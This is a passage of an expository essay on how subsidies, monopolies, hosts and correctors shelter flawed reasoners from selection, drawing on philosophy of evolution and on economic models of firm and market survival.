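# Protected niches in which agents survive despite flawed reasoning

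## The selection argument and what counts as a shelter

The selection filter is the claimed process by which agents that reason badly lose resources, lives or copies until only sound reasoners remain. An agent is anything that acts on beliefs and preferences, such as an animal, a person, a firm or a computer program. Flawed reasoning covers inconsistent beliefs or preferences, invalid inference, and persistent, systematic forecasting errors. Philosophers have used the filter to explain why people can trust their own minds, and the economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman applied a version of it to firms.

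Many flawed reasoners stay alive, or in business, for a long time. Some do so because they have a shelter, an arrangement that weakens the link between an agent's reasoning errors and its loss of the means to continue. A government that pays off a state airline's debts every year shelters the airline's planners from their own bad forecasts. A nurse who catches a doctor's arithmetic slip before the patient gets the dose shelters the doctor. The provider is whoever supplies the shelter and the money or effort it requires.

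### The argument in steps

Written out, the selection argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Errors of reasoning cause bad actions.
2. Bad actions cost the agent resources.
3. Agents that lose resources disappear, or leave fewer successors.
4. Sounder rivals are present and take over what the losers give up.
5. Therefore flawed reasoners vanish.

Each of the four premises is only usually true, and the exceptions compound. If each premise held in 80 per cent of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold together in only about 41 per cent.

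The philosopher W. V. Quine gave the argument its most quoted form in *Natural Kinds* (1969). He wrote that creatures that keep getting their inductions wrong (their inferences from cases they have met to cases they have not) show a "pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die" before they reproduce. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in Epistemology*, Quine was answering a sceptic who doubts that induction is reliable at all, and he found some encouragement in Darwin. Critics object that this answer is circular, since Darwin's theory itself rests on induction. Their objection is about whether natural selection can justify our habits of inference, and it doesn't dispute the factual claim that bad inducers die young.

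In *Rational Thought as a Product of Natural Selection*, Spurway approvingly quotes a blunter version from the biologist G. G. Simpson. A monkey that misjudged the branch it was jumping for soon died, and so left no descendants. All the premises hold in this case: the misjudgement causes the jump, the jump kills the monkey, and monkeys that judge branches better live in the same forest.

Preferences can be flawed as well as beliefs, and philosophers use a thought experiment called the money pump to show how inconsistent preferences drain an agent's money. Suppose a collector prefers a red stamp to a blue one, a blue one to a green one, and a green one to a red one, and will pay a dollar each time to swap a stamp for one she prefers. She starts with the green stamp and pays a dealer to swap it for the blue one, then the blue one for the red one, then the red one for the green one. She now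 has her original stamp and three dollars less, even though she preferred each stamp she received to the one she gave up. If she started with 300 dollars, a hundred rounds would leave her with no money.

Even with circular preferences, the pump works only if someone offers the trades in the right order, the collector keeps accepting them without noticing the pattern, and nobody intervenes. In a town without stamp dealers, her preferences would cost her nothing.

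### Selection rewards what works

One objection is that natural selection has been at work but does not pick out good reasoning. The philosopher Stephen Stich developed it in defence of psychologists whose experiments seemed to show people reasoning badly. *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (Stich 1985) describes an experiment in which Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird asked students which of four half-hidden cards they had to uncover to check a simple if-then rule. Only five of the 128 students got it right. Some philosophers thought that psychologists must be misreading such results, and Stich reconstructs one of their reasons from hints in Daniel Dennett's work. The argument is that true beliefs help an organism cope, so natural selection favours ways of inferring that generally yield true beliefs. Such ways of inferring are rational, and human beings are the product of a very long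 period of selection, so they must infer rationally.

Stich rejects both steps. He disputes the claim that selection favours truth by citing experiments in which the psychologist John Garcia's group gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavour, then a dose of radiation large enough to make them ill. After a single episode the rats avoided the flavour, and other laboratories found the same when the radiation came as much as 12 hours after the meal. The rats did not start avoiding the cage, or pellets of an unusual size. They behaved as though they believed that anything with that taste would make them deathly ill.

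In the laboratory, the rat's belief that the food made it ill is false, because radiation caused the illness. Stich suspects that the belief is mostly false in the wild too, since rats presumably catch many of their illnesses from germs that do not travel in food. He says he has no figures on rat illness, but his point is only that no biologist would be puzzled if his guess were right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a flavoured food causes one illness in 20, that eating the harmful food again lowers a rat's fitness by 100 units, and that giving up a harmless food lowers it by 1. Over 20 illnesses, a rat that always blames the food is wrong 19 times and loses 19 units, while a rat that never blames the food is wrong only once but loses 100.

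Stich argues that the second step, from reliable to rational, fails when a good rule is applied in a situation for which it did not evolve. A certain toad learns in one trial to avoid a noxious millipede, but it will swallow metal BBs for as long as someone rolls them past, until it is too heavy to leap out of danger. Its rule for what to eat generally works in a pond. Stich doubts that this makes it the right rule to apply to BBs, though he has some sympathy with readers who don't know what would count as rational for a toad. He thinks the human cases are similar, because people apply rules of thumb that once served them well to problems that no hunter-gatherer ever faced.

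Stich (1990), in *The Fragmentation of Reason*, extended the criticism to writers who hold that widespread irrationality is biologically impossible. His main reply is that selection favors beliefs and inferences that work, whether or not they are true or valid. The philosophers Roche and Sober reach a compatible result with a model in which organisms that take risks in forming beliefs can be fitter than those that take none.

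The philosopher Richard Feldman also doubts the selection argument, but he argues that some of Stich's criticisms of it rest on unsubstantiated readings of the psychological experiments. His own two objections seem safer. He agrees that selection need not favour reliable ways of forming beliefs, and adds that even if rational strategies would be an advantage, it does not follow that anyone has them. The argument needs its premise about rivals because an advantage that no creature in the population has cannot spread, so a flawed reasoner is in no danger from others with the same flaw.

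The argument also needs a standard of good reasoning that does not depend on who survives. Stich warns against defining a rational strategy as one that natural selection has favoured, because the conclusion then becomes true by definition and has no bearing on the experiments. Tennant (1998), in *Evolution and reason*, argues that if any reasoning creature in any possible world would have to obey the same logical laws, evolution may explain how humans came to grasp those laws, but not why they are valid. The standard therefore has to come from logic, probability theory and the record of an agent's forecasts, which leaves open whether agents who fall short of it disappear.

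Garcia's rats survive without anyone protecting them, even though their belief may be wrong most of the time, because the error doesn't lead to bad actions on balance. So before concluding that a mistake survived because of a shelter, one has to check that the mistake was harmful.

### The definition, and four ways to break the argument

Shelter can be defined more precisely by comparing two otherwise identical agents in the same position, one with the flaw and one without it. The difference between their chances of survival is the flaw's effect. An arrangement outside the agent's own reasoning shelters the flawed agent if that difference would be larger without the arrangement.

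Suppose that over ten years a firm that habitually overestimates demand has a 30 per cent chance of failing, and an otherwise identical firm without the habit has a 10 per cent chance. A state loan guarantee lowers these chances to 12 and 8 per cent. The guarantee is a shelter because it shrinks the difference between the firms from 20 points to 4. If an economic boom instead lowers the chances to 25 and 5 per cent, both firms are better off, but the difference is still 20 points, so the boom is not a shelter.

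Each premise of the selection argument can fail, and each failure corresponds to a different kind of shelter. The stamp collector can illustrate them all.

An uncle who sends the agent three dollars after every round is subsidizing her. She reasons as badly as ever and still loses money on bad trades, but the uncle replaces what she loses, so it no longer follows that her losses will make her disappear. The uncle now bears the losses from the money pump, and the arrangement lasts until he runs out of money or is no longer willing to pay.

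Monopoly and regulation protect an agent by keeping rivals out. Suppose the collector runs the only shop licensed to sell stamps in her town and earns ten dollars a day more than she would with a competitor across the street. She can lose three of those dollars to the dealer each day and still live well. A second shop whose owner had consistent preferences could charge less and take her customers, but that owner can't get a licence. Her customers cover her losses through higher prices, and most of them will never know it.

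A host supplies an ability that the agent lacks. If the collector's husband does all the buying and selling for the household, her circular preferences no longer lead to bad trades with dealers, because his judgement replaces hers. In biology, the host is another organism, and the dependant may lack a faculty entirely.

An operator lets the agent choose and then stops the choice from taking effect. The collector's broker receives her order for the third swap, sees that it would take her back to where she started, and declines to carry it out. The broker is a corrector, meaning a person, program or organism that repairs an agent's errors before they do their full damage. A person who reviews an AI system's commands before they run is also a corrector. The agent still makes the bad decision but suffers little harm from it, and the corrector spends time and attention.

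Real arrangements rarely fit these categories neatly. A public utility may have both a legal monopoly and a promise that the state will cover its losses, and removing only one might change very little. The line between a host and an operator can also blur, since a husband who does the buying today may only check his wife's purchases tomorrow. We need to identify the step at which the link breaks, because that determines what would have to change for the error to start harming the agent.

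### Survival without a shelter

Some errors have little effect on survival, with or without a shelter. A man who is badly mistaken about the number of moons of Saturn eats and sleeps as well as his neighbour, so the twin comparison shows no difference for a shelter to narrow. Spurway is otherwise confident that selection has made human concepts trustworthy, but he concedes that competition tests only those with direct consequences for survival. He counts theological ideas about other worlds among the untested concepts, though not the practices that go with them. Other errors are harmless only in certain surroundings. The toad's appetite for small moving objects did it no particular harm until someone offered it BBs.

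Luck is easier to distinguish from shelter, at least in large numbers. Suppose a thousand traders follow a worthless system, and each has a one-half chance of staying solvent in any given year. After ten years about one is left, and people will probably credit that trader with great skill. No arrangement protected the trader, whose odds in the eleventh year are as bad as in the first. If 900 had survived, luck would be a poor explanation, and it would make sense to look for somebody covering the losses. Luck and shelter are much harder to tell apart when we see a single survivor and know nothing about the others.

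Useful false beliefs raise a more interesting problem, because the error itself helps. In *The evolution of misbelief*, McKay and Dennett (2009) ask whether evolution could have built people to hold certain false beliefs. They consider only those that arise when people's belief-forming systems are working normally, not those caused by a malfunction. To qualify, a false belief must have been systematically adaptive, not just occasionally lucky. It must be a real belief rather than a cautious way of acting that requires no opinion. The benefit must also have come from the belief itself, so a mere by-product of a system that errs on the safe side doesn't count.

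These conditions are demanding, and Garcia's rats may well fail them, since one can describe a rat as playing safe without attributing to it any belief about food. McKay and Dennett also consider whether some delusions work like a shear pin, the metal pin in a boat's drive train that breaks when the propeller hits a log and so saves the engine. *Are clinical delusions adaptive?* explains that, on this comparison, part of the machinery that evaluates beliefs would break under extreme stress and let the rest keep running. Of the candidates they survey, McKay and Dennett accept only positive illusions, such as a moderately inflated view of one's own abilities. *Adaptive value of positive illusions* describes a model of how these illusions might have been adaptive, in which people who overestimated themselves were more ambitious and persistent and so won more of the disputed resources.

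Even that one candidate is disputed. Millikan (2010) questions whether positive illusions meet the criteria. Wilson and Lynn (2010) think that adaptive belief systems rely heavily on false beliefs but that positive illusions are a weak example. McKay and Dennett (2009) report in their response, *Our evolving beliefs about evolved misbelief*, that some commentators saw no convincing evidence of adaptive misbelief while others found it too obvious to need arguing. Whoever is right, a useful false belief can in principle be distinguished from a sheltered error, because losing the belief leaves its holder worse off, whereas a sheltered error starts to hurt its holder only when the shelter is removed.

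The last lookalike is a pair of errors that cancel each other out. Frenkel, Heller and Teper (2017), in *The Endowment Effect as Blessing*, study two biases. The endowment effect is the tendency to value a thing more once one owns it. The winner's curse is the failure to consider what other people's willingness to trade reveals about their goods. In the model, two people each own one good and know the quality of only their own, and they swap if both agree. Both also know how much a good gains in value when it changes hands.

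A numerical example shows how the two biases cancel. Suppose goods are worth between 1 and 3 to their owners, with all values equally likely, and each is worth a third more to the other party. If everyone reasons well, traders offer only goods worth up to 2 to them. Those goods average 1.5 to their owners and therefore 2 to the people who receive them, so no one gains by offering a good worth more than 2. A trader with a complete winner's curse forgets that partners keep their best goods. He expects an average good, worth 2 to its owner and about 2.67 to him, so he will give up a good worth 2.5 for one worth 2 on average. Now add an endowment effect just strong enough that he values his own good at 2.67 when it is worth 2. He then offers only goods worth up to 2, as a trader who reasons well does, although he still makes both errors.

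Frenkel and colleagues prove that there is a family of such matched pairs, ranging from no bias to the full winner's curse with a strong endowment effect. A population with any mixture of these pairs is stable in the barter game. Everyone in it trades as a rational agent would, and an invader with an unmatched pair does strictly worse. They then let people spend a small share *p* of their time on other activities, in which the biases do not cancel and only do harm, so the unbiased type has the advantage. If children copied one parent's type, a few unbiased newcomers would eventually make the whole population unbiased.

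With mixed inheritance, the outcome takes far longer to reach. A child may inherit a bias from one parent without the matching bias from the other, and a single unmatched bias is harmful, so an unbiased newcomer's advantage gradually disappears among the children. The population still evolves towards having no biases, but through a long series of slightly less biased mutants. The length of this series grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*, so halving the time that people spend outside barter roughly doubles the wait.

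This theorem about a model establishes a logical possibility, but its relevance to real people depends on barter having mattered a great deal in prehistory, a claim for which Frenkel and colleagues cite anthropologists. The case also differs from shelter because the same agent has both biases and nobody else bears the losses. A course that taught a trader to avoid the winner's curse but left his endowment effect in place would make him worse at barter, since he would then turn down good trades.

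These cases and shelter together probably don't account for every error that lasts, because selection against errors sometimes seems to be weak. *The Agential View of Misfortune* examines the belief that misfortune is some agent's doing. It finds the belief widespread, sometimes very harmful, unhelpful to those who hold it, and hard to explain as a side effect of generally useful habits. As a partial solution, the paper proposes that the belief benefits people who induce it in others, and that their targets have for some reason developed little resistance. Those who benefit do not cover the believers' losses, so they are not providers and the believers have no shelter.

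### A voter, a bug and a patient

The economist Bryan Caplan describes voters who hold systematically mistaken views of economic policy and vote accordingly. Suppose such a voter favours a policy that would cost each of 100 million citizens 1,000 dollars, and his vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election. The expected cost of his vote is a hundredth of a cent to him, but 10,000 dollars to all citizens together. His error therefore differs from a mistake about the moons of Saturn, which costs little to anyone.

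By the twin comparison, the voter does have a shelter, though an unusual one. Someone who acted on the same belief in his own business would bear the whole loss, while voting spreads the loss so widely that almost none of it falls on the voter. His fellow citizens provide the shelter by bearing the rest, though they never agreed to. The definition doesn't require a shelter to be intended as one. Elections don't exist to protect voters who are wrong about economics, but most monopolies don't exist to protect bad managers either. The useful test is whether somebody else bears the loss. If nobody does, the agent survives because the error does little harm, not because he is sheltered.

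A program with a bug that no input triggers is a harder case, because the fault harms no one. Whether the program has a shelter depends on why the input never comes. If the world doesn't produce it, the program resembles the toad before the BBs arrived, and the bug is a harmless error that could become harmful when the surroundings change. If an engineer has put a filter in front of the program that rejects the dangerous input, the filter is a corrector and the program has a shelter. The two programs may have identical code and the same clean record, so inspecting an agent without its situation can't reveal whether it has a shelter.

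Suppose a patient on life support reasons perfectly. He would die within minutes if the machine stopped, but his death would have nothing to do with bad reasoning. The machine supports him without sheltering him, because he has no reasoning errors for it to shield him from. If the patient in the next bed wrongly believes that food is poison, and the hospital feeds him by tube, the same kind of equipment does shelter him. Dependence and flawed reasoning often occur together, but one is not evidence of the other, so an agent's collapse when its support ends does not show that it reasoned badly.

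### Death, learning and replacement

An agent that has lost its shelter, or never had one, is exposed to the consequences of its errors. The selection argument conflates several possible outcomes. The agent may die, in the broad sense that includes bankruptcy and deletion, and its errors disappear with it unless it has already passed them on. It may learn, and survive without the error. Or someone may replace it, as when shareholders dismiss a manager and the firm continues under another.

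An agent can learn from a loss only if the loss reaches it in a form it can connect with the mistake. The toad learns to avoid the millipede because the millipede is noxious, but it never learns to avoid BBs because they taste of nothing and the harm comes all at once, on the day it has to jump. People get clearer signals and still don't always use them. Wason and Johnson-Laird let some of their subjects uncover a card that proved the rule false, and many agreed that it did but insisted that they had not needed to see it. In another experiment that Stich reports, the experimenters falsely told people that they were good or bad at spotting genuine suicide notes, then explained the deception and showed them the instruction sheet that had fixed the scores in advance. Those who had been told they were good still rated themselves well above the rest. The subjects in these studies had little to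 lose by being wrong, so the results are weak evidence of what people would learn from a heavy loss, but they do show that telling people about a mistake does not always correct it.

A shelter can prevent learning as well as death. The collector whose uncle refunds every round has no reason to look for the pattern in her trades, but she might look for it if she had lost 30 dollars of her own. She can also learn more from a broker who refuses the third swap and tells her why than from one who quietly cancels it.

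Unlike death, replacement involves someone choosing a successor, so whether the error persists depends on that person's judgement. If shareholders dismiss a manager for overly optimistic forecasts and then hire the candidate with the most optimistic forecast, the new manager has the same flaw.

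## Which reasoning errors competition removes when nothing shelters the agent

According to the selection argument, a firm that keeps hiring over-optimistic managers should lose out to a firm that hires better ones. Since 1950, economists have studied whether and how quickly this happens when nothing protects the firm. Their results give a baseline for recognizing shelters, because an error's survival isn't evidence that the agent is protected if the error would also have survived open competition.

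### A race in which everyone loafs

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that a firm survives by making a positive profit, whatever reasoning or luck produced it. "Even in a world of stupid men there would still be profits," he wrote. He compared competition to a race in which the fastest runner wins even if all the runners loaf. A firm that overestimates demand by 20 per cent is fairly safe among rivals that overestimate it by 30.

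To show how little foresight the process needs, Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where the traffic will be once the tanks run dry, even though no traveller planned anything. Onlookers will be tempted to credit the travellers still moving with wisdom, but if the petrol supplies move to another road, different travellers will look wise.

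Alchian also warned against taking a firm's long survival as proof of good judgement. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off to toss coins. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss loses the lead. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years.

Alchian thought that real managers imitate and experiment rather than act at random. They copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, such as a customary markup or advertising policy. Copying can spread a useless habit as easily as a useful one if successful firms happen to share both. Experimenting can leave a manager short of the best policy. Alchian's analogy is a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of the rock it is on but may never reach the top of the mound, because it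 would first have to go down. When conditions keep changing, a manager can't tell whether the last experiment was an improvement.

*The Methodology of Positive Economics* (Friedman, 1953) makes a stronger claim than Alchian's. In a passage quoted in *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), Friedman says that natural selection among firms helps to validate the assumption that they maximize profits. If every firm in an industry overestimates demand by at least 20 per cent, Alchian's argument implies that the least optimistic firm survives, but Friedman's conclusion requires a firm that doesn't make the mistake at all.

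Stephen Enke tried to close this gap in 1951. He argued that where firms actively compete, only those that have "almost or completely" optimized, by luck or skill, will earn the normal profits they need to survive. He excluded isolated monopolies because they lack rivals. Alchian had already rejected a similar argument, that perfect competition makes positive profit and maximum profit the same thing. He thought it hid an important difference behind a very implausible assumption. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary and mainstream economists both still claim Alchian's paper, with mainstream economists treating it as a defence of profit maximization.

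### Firms that live on their own profits

Sidney Winter, first alone and then with Richard Nelson, modelled how bad decisions shrink a firm, which Friedman and Enke had not done. They assumed that firms expand out of retained earnings, the profits not paid out to owners. In their model, as Blume and Easley describe it, prices stay fixed and all firms have access to the same technology. The firm with the best decision rule earns the most on its capital, reinvests the most, and eventually makes up nearly the whole industry.

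This can take a long time. Suppose that two firms start with equal capital and reinvest everything, but one earns 10 per cent a year and the other 7 per cent. After a century the weaker firm still has about 6 per cent of their combined capital. It has never made a loss, and its capital has grown more than 800-fold.

The model depends heavily on its fixed prices. Nelson and Winter noted that the ranking of decision rules by profit might change with market conditions. In 2002 Blume and Easley let prices respond to what firms do, and found that only profit maximizers remain if the economy settles into a steady state. But the economy may never settle, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones in the meantime, because a firm's growth changes the prices that made it profitable. For example, a bakery chain that uses a lot of gas and few workers might earn more than a rival that does the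 reverse while gas is cheap. As the chain expands, it raises the price of gas, perhaps until the rival earns more. This example shows how a ranking can reverse, but not how an inefficient firm can drive out an efficient one, which Blume and Easley also showed.

Chance can also ruin a firm that reasons well. Dutta and Radner showed in 1999 that the decision rules that give a firm the best odds of long-run survival are not the ones that maximize the expected present value of its dividends. A firm that maximizes this value, as its owners should want, keeps a limited reserve and pays out the rest. Suppose one year in five is bad and the reserve covers four bad years in a row. The chance that the next five years are all bad is 1 in 3,125, but over a long enough history such a run will come and the firm will fail.

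Mandler (2013), in *Irrationality-proofness*, reaches a result closer to Friedman's without relying on growth. He assumes that rational firms have technology at least as good as that of irrational firms, and that production has constant returns to scale, so doubling all inputs doubles output. At the resulting prices, a well-run firm only breaks even, so a firm that wastes anything makes a loss and has to close. Both assumptions matter. If returns diminish as firms grow, well-run firms earn a profit, and a badly run firm can waste up to that amount and stay open. Mandler thinks constant returns are plausible in the long run but doubtful in the short run, when firms are stuck with the equipment they have.

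Mandler's irrational consumers fare differently from his irrational firms. Consumers who spend a fixed budget foolishly get less satisfaction from it but don't go broke, so competition doesn't force them to correct the mistake. They therefore keep making many errors even when nothing shelters them. Mandler acknowledges that this conclusion needs qualifying when consumers also invest, because investors who bet on false beliefs can lose their wealth to others.

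Investors can also keep a firm with bad plans going when it has no retained earnings, by lending it money or buying its shares. Blume and Easley point out that, in a complete market, investors with correct expectations would never finance such a firm. If some investors have false expectations, the firm can last as long as those investors have money.

### Why false beliefs lose money

A market is complete if people can trade a claim on every possible future event, such as a contract that pays one dollar if it rains in Paris on a given day. A trader fails to survive in such a market if his consumption shrinks toward zero. Sandroni proved in 2000 that, in a standard model of a complete market, if all traders are equally patient and some have correct beliefs, only traders with correct beliefs survive. In 2006 Blume and Easley extended this result to any complete market in an economy whose total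 resources stay within fixed bounds.

The explanation depends on what each trader considers impossible. Suppose a coin is fair, but one trader is certain that it lands heads 60 per cent of the time. He is sure that the share of heads will settle at 60 per cent over an endless series of tosses, so he will sell, at almost any price, everything he would own in a future where it settles at 50 per cent. A trader who knows the coin is fair buys it. The share does settle at 50 per cent, and by then the first trader has sold everything he would have consumed.

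The survival index makes this precise. It takes its simplest form when the states of the world are independent and identically distributed, meaning that each round's outcome has the same probabilities whatever happened before:

survival index = ln β − Σ p(s) ln [p(s) / q(s)]

Here β is the trader's discount factor, which measures patience. A trader with a β of 0.95 values satisfaction next round at 95 per cent of the same satisfaction now. p(s) is the true probability of outcome *s*, and q(s) is the probability the trader assigns to it. The sum is the relative entropy of the truth with respect to the trader's beliefs. It is zero when the beliefs are correct and rises as they get worse.

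In a complete market with bounded resources, a trader whose index is below another's vanishes. *Market selection and learning under model misspecification* (Bottazzi, Giachini and Ottaviani, 2023) proves a general version of this result, in which beliefs and probabilities can change over time. The index does not depend on attitudes to risk, so two traders with the same beliefs and patience have the same prospects even if one is more cautious.

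### The price of being wrong about a coin

An example calculated for this report, not taken from a published result, shows how fast this process works. Two equally patient traders start with 100 dollars each and bet repeatedly on a fair coin. Both have logarithmic utility, meaning that each doubling of their consumption adds the same satisfaction, so they divide their money between the outcomes in proportion to their beliefs. The mistaken trader thinks heads has probability 0.6, so he puts 60 dollars on heads and 40 on tails. The accurate trader puts 50 on each.

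People who backed the right side share the 200 dollars in proportion to their stakes. If the coin lands heads, the mistaken trader gets 60/110 of the money, or about 109 dollars, and the accurate one gets 91. If it lands tails, the mistaken trader gets 40/90, or about 89 dollars, and the accurate one gets 111. The ratio of the mistaken trader's wealth to the accurate trader's is therefore 1.2 after heads and 0.8 after tails, and each later toss multiplies it by 1.2 or 0.8. Spending between rounds doesn't change the ratio, because both spend the same fraction of their wealth.

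One head and one tail together multiply the ratio by 0.96, so it typically shrinks by about 2 per cent a round and halves in about 34 rounds. After about 225 rounds the mistaken trader typically has 1 per cent of their joint wealth. To shelter him from this error and keep him level, someone outside the bet would have to add about 2.1 per cent of his wealth every round.

Other beliefs about the same coin give very different figures.

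| Believed probability of heads | Rounds until the wealth ratio halves | Rounds until 1% of joint wealth | Top-up needed per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | about 3,500 | about 23,000 | 0.02% |
| 0.55 | 138 | 914 | 0.5% |
| 0.6 | 34 | 225 | 2.1% |
| 0.7 | 8 | 53 | 9.1% |
| 0.9 | between 1 and 2 | 9 | 67% |

For modest errors, the loss grows with the square of the mistake, so a trader who is half as wrong lasts about four times as long. Competition removes large errors quickly but hardly affects small ones, which also need very little shelter. Survival time also depends on how often the agent makes decisions. If each coin toss stands for a daily trade, 225 rounds take less than a year, but if it stands for a decision that a firm makes once a year, they take more than two centuries. A firm that has made a moderate error in its annual forecasts for 30 years may therefore have survived without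 any shelter.

Luck can also leave the mistaken trader richer than the accurate one, with a probability of about 30 per cent after 34 rounds and about 7 per cent after 225. Across many such pairs, the average wealth ratio doesn't fall at all, because 1.2 and 0.8 average to exactly 1. A few very lucky traders keep the average up while nearly all the others fall behind.

The mistaken trader can still win if he is patient enough. Suppose his discount factor is 0.98 and the accurate trader's is 0.95. The accurate trader's index is −0.051. The mistaken trader's is −0.041, of which about −0.020 comes from impatience and −0.020 from his false belief (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). His index is higher, so he ends up with all the wealth, even though he still believes the coin favours heads. His patience doesn't count as a shelter because it is his own trait.

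### Risk-takers and missing markets

Economists call people who trade on false beliefs noise traders. De Long and co-authors showed in 1990 that noise traders can earn higher expected returns than rational ones, because their mistakes lead them to take on more risk. Blume and Easley reply that expected returns don't determine who survives. A gamble that multiplies a trader's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal chances gains 5 per cent on average, but one win and one loss leave him with 90 per cent of what he started with. If he keeps staking everything, he will almost surely go broke.

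A 1991 paper by the same group went further and argued that overconfident traders can come to dominate a market. Blume and Easley object that the traders in that model are not really trading with one another, because prices do not respond to what they do. If overconfident traders held most of the wealth, prices would reflect their beliefs, and rational traders might profit by betting against them.

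Competition for wealth can also eliminate rational traders, even when nobody holds a false belief. In 1992, Blume and Easley compared fixed rules for saving and investing, and found that the rule with the highest expected growth rate of wealth share wins. A trader with logarithmic utility, correct beliefs and the highest savings rate follows such a rule. Other rational traders, whose tastes lead them to invest differently, can lose everything to people whose rules make no sense as rational choices. This is consistent with the claim that attitudes to risk are irrelevant in complete markets, because that claim applies to traders who also choose how much to save, whereas the 1992 result holds even between rules with equal savings rates.

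Real markets are incomplete. Nobody can buy insurance against every career setback, or a claim on every possible state of the economy in 2060. Blume and Easley showed in 2006 that the selection result can fail in such markets. In one of their cases, some traders are irrationally optimistic about an asset and bid up its price. Rational traders see that it is overpriced, so they consume more now and save less. This is the correct decision at those prices, but wealth accumulates with the people who save, and the rational traders eventually disappear from the market. The optimists survive without any subsidy because their error leads them to save more.

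These outcomes are possible, but economists do not know how common they are. Sandroni pointed out that traders with logarithmic utility and correct beliefs keep an advantage even in incomplete markets. Blume and Easley wrote in 2007 that the connection between a market's structure and who survives in it was not well understood.

### When every trader's model is wrong

Theorems about complete markets usually assume that at least one trader knows the truth or can learn it. Bottazzi and colleagues drop this assumption. In their simulations the world has two states, and the traders consider only two theories, one giving state 1 a probability of 0.3 and the other 0.8. The actual probability is 0.6, so both theories are false.

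One trader learns by Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise probabilities given new evidence, and soon becomes nearly certain of 0.8, the better of the two theories. A second trader underreacts, revising his opinion less than Bayes' rule requires. He never settles on either theory, so his forecasts fall between them, closer to the truth. A third trader averages the second trader's last ten forecasts, and a fourth uses only the most recent outcome. The third trader ends up with all the consumption, and the Bayesian's share falls fastest.

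The ranking of the traders depends on how the states are generated. When the true probability is 0.25, which no mixture of 0.3 and 0.8 can match, the first three traders all settle on 0.3 and share the market, while the forgetful one is driven out. When states tend to persist, with state 1 following itself 75 per cent of the time and following state 2 only 15 per cent of the time, the last outcome is a good guide to the next. The forgetful trader's short memory happens to suit these conditions, and he takes the whole market in fewer than 100 rounds.

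Underreaction is an error by the usual standard of probability theory, but when the evidence can't lead anyone to the truth, it can partly make up for considering only false theories. The underreactor's forecasts are still systematically wrong. Even so, Massari proved in 2020 that an underreacting trader is never driven out by a Bayesian with the same false theories and the same patience, and sometimes drives the Bayesian out. So underreaction, which has survived among professional forecasters, who all work with simplified models, may not need shelter from competition.

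Bottazzi and colleagues also describe ways a trader can survive whatever the truth is. He can give some weight to every other trader's predictions and shift towards those that have done best, which requires knowing what all of them believe. Or he can hold beliefs that lead him always to consume his own income, so that he never loses any of it to better forecasters. Traders in these models receive an income every round and are driven out only because they can sign away all of it in advance. A law against doing so would keep a trader with false beliefs in the market.

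### Rational agents who perish together

*Darwinian Adverse Selection* (Kuhle, 2015) presents a model in which competition eliminates the rational agents. Kuhle introduces it with an example of two ferries, one well maintained and one leaking. All rational passengers board the sound ferry, while irrational passengers may board either. If only the sound ferry sinks, all the rational passengers drown, but some irrational ones survive.

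In the model, agents choose between two technologies every round, and those who choose wrongly are eliminated. The first technology is right with a probability above one half, so rational agents always choose it. Irrational agents choose it only some of the time, each independently of the others. All the rational agents are therefore eliminated the first time the second technology is right, which eventually happens. Kuhle proves that some irrational agents survive to any date.

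He obtains a similar result for investors. The rational ones all hold the same diversified portfolio, so they all go bankrupt in a severe crash. The irrational ones each put everything into a single asset picked at random, and a few pick one that does well in the crash.

Each irrational agent still fares worse than each rational one. Suppose the first technology is right 90 per cent of the time and irrational agents choose it 80 per cent of the time. A rational agent has about a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten rounds, and an irrational one about 5 per cent. The irrational group outlasts the rational one only because Kuhle's population is infinite, so even a tiny surviving fraction of it still contains agents.

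With 1,000 agents of each kind, the irrational group is very likely to have survivors after ten rounds. After 50 rounds, the chance that any remain is below 1 in 3,000, while the rational group has about a 1 in 200 chance of being intact. The result would be more robust if survivors multiplied. If each survivor left two successors, an irrational group that got through the early rounds would tend to grow, but the rational group would still disappear in its first bad round.

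Kuhle's argument is strongest where agents reason alike, face a common risk, and can replace their losses. If some mistaken agents survive in that setting, we can infer that their mistakes differed, and we don't need a provider to explain their survival.

### A defence of the filter

The philosopher Kobi Finestone thinks that the selection filter can still support a central assumption of modern economics, that people make no systematic forecasting errors. In *Darwinian rational expectations*, Finestone (2022) uses the example of farmers who plant according to last season's price. After a bad harvest the price is high, so they plant too much and the price drops, and then they plant too little. Economists have explained how farmers might escape this cycle through reasoning or statistics, but Finestone's farmers need neither, because those with the worst forecasts are the most likely to go bankrupt.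 Over time, the farmers who remain are those who forecast well.

Three conditions have to hold. The farmers' forecasts must differ, or selection cannot favor some over others. Each farmer must keep using the same forecasting procedure, since otherwise the farmers who fail this year may not be the ones who would have forecast badly next year. And farmers who go bankrupt must stop farming. Finestone also assumes that accurate forecasters are more likely to prosper. He offers an analogy with biology instead of a formal model, and suggests testing the idea by simulation.

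His assumption about accuracy holds in the complete markets of Sandroni's theorem, among equally patient traders. It fails for the rational savers who lose out to optimists when markets are incomplete. Finestone's conditions also don't support his conclusion that only farmers with rational expectations remain in the limit. If no farmer starts with the right forecasting procedure, bankruptcy can at best leave the least bad one, as in Alchian's race. The right forecast also changes as farmers leave. While most farmers overplant after a high price, the best forecast is a low price. Once enough of them have gone bankrupt, that forecast is too pessimistic, so a procedure that did well at first may later do badly.

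Finestone's account needs only the kind of bankruptcy that forces an agent to sell everything and leave the market. He concedes in a note that many legal forms of bankruptcy let the debtor keep some assets and stay. A farmer who writes off his debts in court and plants again next spring still uses the same forecasting procedure.

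## Subsidy: when someone else covers the losses

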